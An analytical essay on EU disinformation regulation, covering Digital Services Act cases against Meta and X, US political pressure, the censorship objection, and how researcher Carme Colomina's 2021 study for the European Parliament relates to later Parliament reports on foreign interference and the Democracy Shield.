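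On 3 December 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The case concerns fraud, but a company that keeps reporting the same election risk and does little about it could face the same finding.

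Another case tests whether the law can work when the harm is obvious. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's chatbot Grok to undress and sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the week she wrote, but she asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. She argues that if the Commission can't act effectively here, there is little hope that it can do so against more contested kinds of harm. Disinformation is one of these, since much of it is legal and people disagree about what counts.

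The courts have mostly upheld the law's main structure. Amazon argued that the special regime for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, but the EU's General Court rejected all its arguments in November 2025. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, also lost a challenge to its designation as a very large platform and appealed. TikTok and Meta won cases about the fees they pay for supervision, but the Commission appealed both rulings.

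### Pressure from Washington

Seven weeks before the X fine, Colomina gave a lecture in Barcelona on the changing world order. In the published version, *Geopolítica de la complexitat*, Colomina Saló (2026) accuses the EU of clinging to the mistaken belief that fearful "pragmatism" towards Trump will save it from American reprisals. Ten days after the fine, CIDOB's researchers finished *The World in 2026*, a collective forecast that Colomina (2025) coordinated and edited. It goes further, referring to the EU's "vassalage to Trump".

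The US government reacted angrily to the decision. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called it an attack on "all American tech platforms and the American people", as quoted by The European Conservative. That same month the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and four people from organisations that oppose online hate, according to Simpere (2026) in *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules*. The US government has also said it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, Law360 reports in *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

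These reprisals followed a decision to enforce the law, so they don't prove that restraint would have failed. The 2025 tariffs are better evidence for Colomina, because Trump imposed them while the Commission was still delaying the X case.

"Vassalage" is too strong a word for digital law, though. Ara's *The EU faces a new political actor* (2026) reported in February that European leaders had given way on trade and military spending, but none had shown openness to changing digital rules at Washington's request. Peers points out that the Commission left out the DSA when it proposed loosening other technology laws in late 2025. The media law scholar Matthias Kettemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*, says the cases against X, Meta and TikTok show that the Commission takes its own law seriously.

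However, Geese (2026), a German Green member of the European Parliament, accuses the Commission of deliberately not using the DSA to the full. She was responding to social media rules proposed by Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and thought the DSA already made nearly all of them possible. The slow progress on disinformation supports her and Colomina, but it doesn't establish that fear of Trump is the reason, because the unfinished parts of the X and Meta cases are, as Peers notes, the hardest legally as well as the most politically sensitive.

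### Is the DSA a censorship law?

Critics on the right often make this objection badly. MCC Brussels, a think tank with close ties to Viktor Orbán, claims in *A shield against democracy* that the Democracy Shield protects the Commission from domestic dissent, but its 50 measures are mostly voluntary and unlikely to do that. The Conservative's *The €120 Million Fine Imposed on X* (2025) makes a better point in criticizing the Commission's discretion.

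A stronger version of the objection would be that nobody can say precisely what the law means by a negative effect on civic discourse, or how much a platform must do to reduce it. The Commission decides, and it is a political body with its own interest in debates about migration, Ukraine or the EU itself. A company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover has good reason to remove or bury lawful posts that might cause trouble. It can do so without a court finding the posts illegal, and the people who wrote them may never learn that a regulator's preferences played a part. Colomina and Pérez-Soler made a very similar point about the Code, but companies now face a penalty if they do too little.

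In her lecture, Colomina answers American critics by saying that their country called the EU undemocratic for regulating social networks and is now subduing its own media. This may well show American hypocrisy, but the EU's rules could still be undemocratic.

Daphne Keller, an American specialist in platform law, gives a better reply about the X case in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'* (2025). She says the fine enforced "normal, boring requirements" and had nothing to do with what users may post. She is right about that decision, because X can comply with all three parts of it without deleting any opinions. More generally, the DSA lets users contest removals, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Elected governments and members of the European Parliament also approved the law, as Peers stresses.

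None of this settles what would happen if the Commission fined a platform for doing too little about election disinformation. In the Amazon judgment, the court accepted that requiring the company to offer recommendations without profiling restricted its freedom of expression. It found the restriction justified, partly because European human rights law protects commercial speech less than political speech. A platform defending lawful posts about an election would therefore have a much stronger case. The fines against X, Temu and AliExpress did not involve that argument.

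## How did her work reach the European Parliament, and what can be shown of its influence?

A European Parliament committee that wants outside expertise can request a study. One of Parliament's policy departments then hires researchers to write it and publishes the result. The researchers are responsible for the study's content, and Parliament does not have to adopt any of it.

Colomina co-wrote one of these studies, *The Impact of Disinformation on Democratic Processes and Human Rights* (2021), with Héctor Sànchez Margalef, a colleague at CIDOB, and Richard Youngs, who works on EU foreign policy and democracy at Carnegie Europe. The Subcommittee on Human Rights, which deals mainly with countries outside the EU, wanted advice on disinformation and received the study in April 2021. It is the best-documented link between Colomina's research and Parliament.

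### Two ways to damage rights

The European Parliament published the 54-page study, whose thesis is that disinformation undermines human rights and democracy, but that measures against it can undermine them too.

In *Information Integrity*, the English version of her essay on the UN's plans, Colomina (2024) cites the study and lists the rights she had in mind: freedom of thought, privacy, democratic participation, and economic, social and cultural rights. Disinformation affects these rights in very different ways, and the case for an effect is stronger for some than for others.

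The harm to participation is the easiest to see, because someone who stays at home after reading a false polling date loses their vote. Among the economic and social rights, health is a good example, because a hoax about vaccines can kill people who believe it. Privacy is less straightforward, because a campaign that profiles voters without their knowledge harms them through the profiling itself, even if everything it tells them is true.

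It is hardest to show that disinformation violates freedom of thought. A person who believes a lie has still made up their own mind, however badly informed, and the experiments on feeds and chatbots found modest shifts in opinion, far short of a loss of control. International law also treats freedom of thought as absolute, so if ordinary persuasion could violate it, a government could justify almost any restriction on speech as protecting people's minds.

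That danger falls under the other half of the thesis, which has better support. In March 2020 Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread false or distorted claims that hindered the response to the pandemic. Journalists had reason to fear such a law whether or not prosecutors used it much. Colomina and her co-authors concluded that Covid-19 had made both problems worse, bringing more intense waves of disinformation and setbacks for rights and democracy.

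In her 2024 essay, Colomina writes that authoritarian-leaning regimes use the concepts of information disorder to attack critics and even criminalise civil society groups. She also notes Guterres's complaint that governments impose blanket internet shutdowns, which may have no legal basis. Shutdowns prevent people from correcting false rumours as well as from spreading them.

### Advice for EU foreign policy

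The study's recommendations concern EU foreign policy, which had begun to address disinformation by 2021. The three researchers thought it could put more emphasis on human rights. They recommended that the EU make countering disinformation part of its global human rights and democracy policies, and they devoted a chapter to initiatives around the world that already took a rights-based approach.

Colomina, Sánchez Margalef and Youngs (2021) examined legislation and the actions of companies and civil society. Responses ranged from codes of practice to networks that check and debunk false stories. Companies had found it very difficult to pursue all the disinformation on their services. Among other measures, they recommended support for local initiatives and human rights training.

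Under this approach, an EU embassy could pay for local fact-checkers and also protest when the host government jails a reporter under a "fake news" law. An embassy concerned only with exposing Russian propaganda might do neither. Training and local projects have limited effect where the government itself is the main source of falsehoods. To change such a government's behaviour, the EU would need to put trade or aid at risk, and it often has other interests to protect.

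### Searching for traces in the 2022 report

Any influence the study had would most likely show in the work of INGE, the special committee on foreign interference and disinformation that Parliament set up in 2020. Nine months after the study came out, INGE adopted the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022) by 25 votes to 8, with one abstention. The full Parliament adopted it in March 2022 as a non-binding resolution calling on the Commission and member states to act.

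The report does not mention Colomina, CIDOB or the 2021 study in its text or its 31 footnotes. Most of the footnotes cite EU laws and Parliament's own resolutions. The few outside sources include an OECD report on lobbying and research by the Alliance for Securing Democracy on covert foreign money. Colomina's study was for a different committee. INGE did acknowledge the six studies it had commissioned itself, on subjects such as platform regulation and political financing, and it invited their authors to present their findings.

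It is plausible that the study reached INGE even though it was not cited, but there is no record that it did. Sandra Kalniete, the Latvian member who drafted the report, wrote that she had prepared by "extensive reading of studies and news articles", but she did not list them. Raphaël Glucksmann, who chaired INGE, also sat on the Subcommittee on Human Rights.

### Similar arguments, different sources

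Some passages of the report resemble the second half of the thesis in Colomina's 2021 study. INGE wanted every measure against foreign interference to respect fundamental rights, including people's ability to communicate anonymously and without censorship. It also wanted the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency to check definitions for bias. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already requires EU institutions to respect free expression, so members of Parliament didn't need a study to reach this position.

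The closest match concerns politicians' accounts. INGE objected to platforms' "arbitrary decisions" to suppress the accounts of elected officials, and said platforms should do so only under clear legislation, with independent democratic oversight and a right of appeal. Colomina and Pérez-Soler make almost the same argument about Trump, but their article discusses the June 2022 revision of the Code of Practice, so it came out after INGE's report and could not have influenced it. It is also unlikely that they took the argument from INGE. Angela Merkel had made the point before either text appeared.

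Parliament was also reading other researchers. *Disinformation and propaganda* (2021), a parallel European Parliament study by different outside authors, found that falsehoods had particularly strong effects when spread by people with high political authority whom citizens trusted. Colomina made much the same point about politicians in 2024. A member of Parliament who raised it could have taken it from either source or from seeing Trump dispute the 2020 election.

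INGE's recommendations also show why the double thesis matters. The committee warned that giving platforms more responsibility for removing content must not lead to the arbitrary removal of legal content. But it also wanted consequences for platforms that ignored a "requirement to take down disinformation". Since most disinformation is legal, it is hard to see how a platform could satisfy both demands.

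INGE also argued that Russian state-funded channels such as RT and Sputnik were not real media and should not have the same rights as democratic media. It asked the Commission to study minimum standards that regulators could use to revoke licences. In early March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU suspended both outlets' broadcasts, and its General Court upheld the measure against RT France that July. The EU had good reasons to act against propaganda for a war of aggression, but the rule INGE proposed was broader, and a government that can decide which outlets count as real media can use that power against its critics. If INGE's members read the 2021 study, it did not make them cautious about this risk.

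### How foreign is the problem?

INGE and Colomina differ most over where disinformation comes from. INGE described interference as "conducted overwhelmingly by Russia and China" and called their campaigns the main source of disinformation in Europe. Colomina treats outside interference and a society's own divisions as parts of the same problem.

The committee also considered domestic causes. It wrote that long-running foreign campaigns had "already contributed to the emergence of home-grown disinformation", and that foreign powers' use of domestic allies blurs the line between foreign and domestic disinformation. It wanted governments to find out which parts of society were most vulnerable and address the reasons. It was worried about the role of Hungary, a member state, in spreading disinformation to neighbouring countries.

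Even so, INGE presents home-grown disinformation mostly as something foreigners helped to create. That leaves out parties that lie about their opponents for their own reasons and website owners who want advertising money. This is partly because the committee's mandate was to investigate foreign interference. A committee with that mandate will hear mostly from experts on Russia and China, and its report can't show how large the foreign share of disinformation is because nobody asked the committee to measure the rest.

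Clare Daly, an Irish member from The Left group, attacked the report in a minority position. She thought the most consequential interference in EU democracy came from large concentrations of capital, foreign and European. In her view, the majority had exaggerated the threats from Russia and China, ignored the material causes of Europeans' distrust, and created security grounds for limiting free expression. She said the report was so unbalanced that it was itself disinformation.

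Like Daly, Colomina worries about corporate power, internal causes and the harm countermeasures can do to rights. But she never suggests that Russian interference is mainly an invention of Russia's opponents. Russia invaded Ukraine a month after INGE's vote, which made Daly's charge of exaggeration much harder to defend, although the invasion is not evidence of how much disinformation comes from Moscow. Of the eight members who voted against the report, only Daly and Manu Pineda came from The Left. The other six included members of nationalist parties and of Viktor Orbán's Fidesz.

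### The 2026 report on the Democracy Shield

INGE had asked Parliament to set up a permanent body to follow up its recommendations, but Parliament created two more temporary committees instead. The second, set up in December 2024, examined the European Democracy Shield, the Commission's largely voluntary plan for protecting democracy.

That committee adopted its own report on 23 June 2026. Members wanted binding tools, stronger sanctions, more accountability for platforms and a fully fledged EU centre for democratic resilience, according to the European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026). Ancsy (2026) reported in *Az EP különbizottsága elfogadta az Európai Demokráciapajzs megerősítését célzó javaslatokat*, for the Hungarian-language site Hír.ma, that they wanted the centre to have a binding legal basis, its own budget and the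 participation of every member state. The Commission's plan had not included any of these features.

Colomina had reason to welcome these demands, since she had long complained about rules without obligations or penalties, but what the committee wrote can be explained without her influence. INGE had already asked in 2022 for an independent, well-resourced centre on interference and "information integrity", binding rules on platforms, and sanctions against foreign actors. Critics of the Commission's plan had also pointed out the new centre's weaknesses.

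Parliament's view of where the threat comes from has changed little. According to Ancsy, the 2026 report names Russia as the primary danger to Europe's democratic integrity and says that Belarus, China, Iran and North Korea are involved in similar activities. Besides false stories, it describes sabotage, espionage, cyberattacks and signal jamming. Members also called for an investigation into evidence that officials under Hungary's previous government had spied on EU and national institutions, and into suspicions that sensitive information had been shared with Russia. Even in this case, where the suspects are European, the concern is that they were helping a foreign power.

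The full Parliament adopted the report on 15 September, according to BlackSeaNews' *Європарламент схвалив практичні рекомендації для ЄС з протидії зловмисному впливу РФ*. RTP's *Escudo Europeu da Democracia* (2026) led with Russia as the main threat, and said members were especially worried about sensitive moments such as elections and had defended media freedom. In Luxembourg, Tageblatt's *Die EU will sich vor ausländischer Einflussnahme schützen* (2026) also put foreign influence in its headline. Both articles say little about the domestic politicians and media owners whom Colomina considers very effective at spreading falsehoods.

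### Other ways of reaching policymakers

Some of Colomina's influence may never be cited. Many graduates of the College of Europe go on to work for EU institutions, and some will have taken her course on EU communications. They might use her ideas in their jobs, but it would be hard to separate those ideas from everything else they learned. CIDOB's conference on threats to democracy in autumn 2025 was another chance to bring her subject to a wider audience, but showing that it had influence would take a changed policy or an official's own account.

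Colomina has also addressed governments beyond the EU. In *Information Integrity and AI Regulation*, a policy brief that the Mexican think tank Ethos posted in November 2025, Colomina, Gonzalez and García (2025) urged the G20 to create a high-level task force on AI and information integrity. They also wanted internet companies to be open about their algorithms and accountable for their effects on human rights.

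The brief continues the argument of the 2021 study. It recommends rules that protect people from hate speech while preserving free expression, based on standards such as the UN's Rabat Plan of Action. Under the Rabat plan, courts should consider six factors, including the speaker's intent and the likelihood of harm, before treating speech as criminal incitement to hatred. This safeguard is much more precise than a general promise to respect rights, but it was designed for incitement, and most false claims about an election don't incite hatred.

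The brief's title also uses "information integrity", the UN term that Colomina had questioned a year earlier. Influence is easier to see in this case, but it is the institutions' influence on her.
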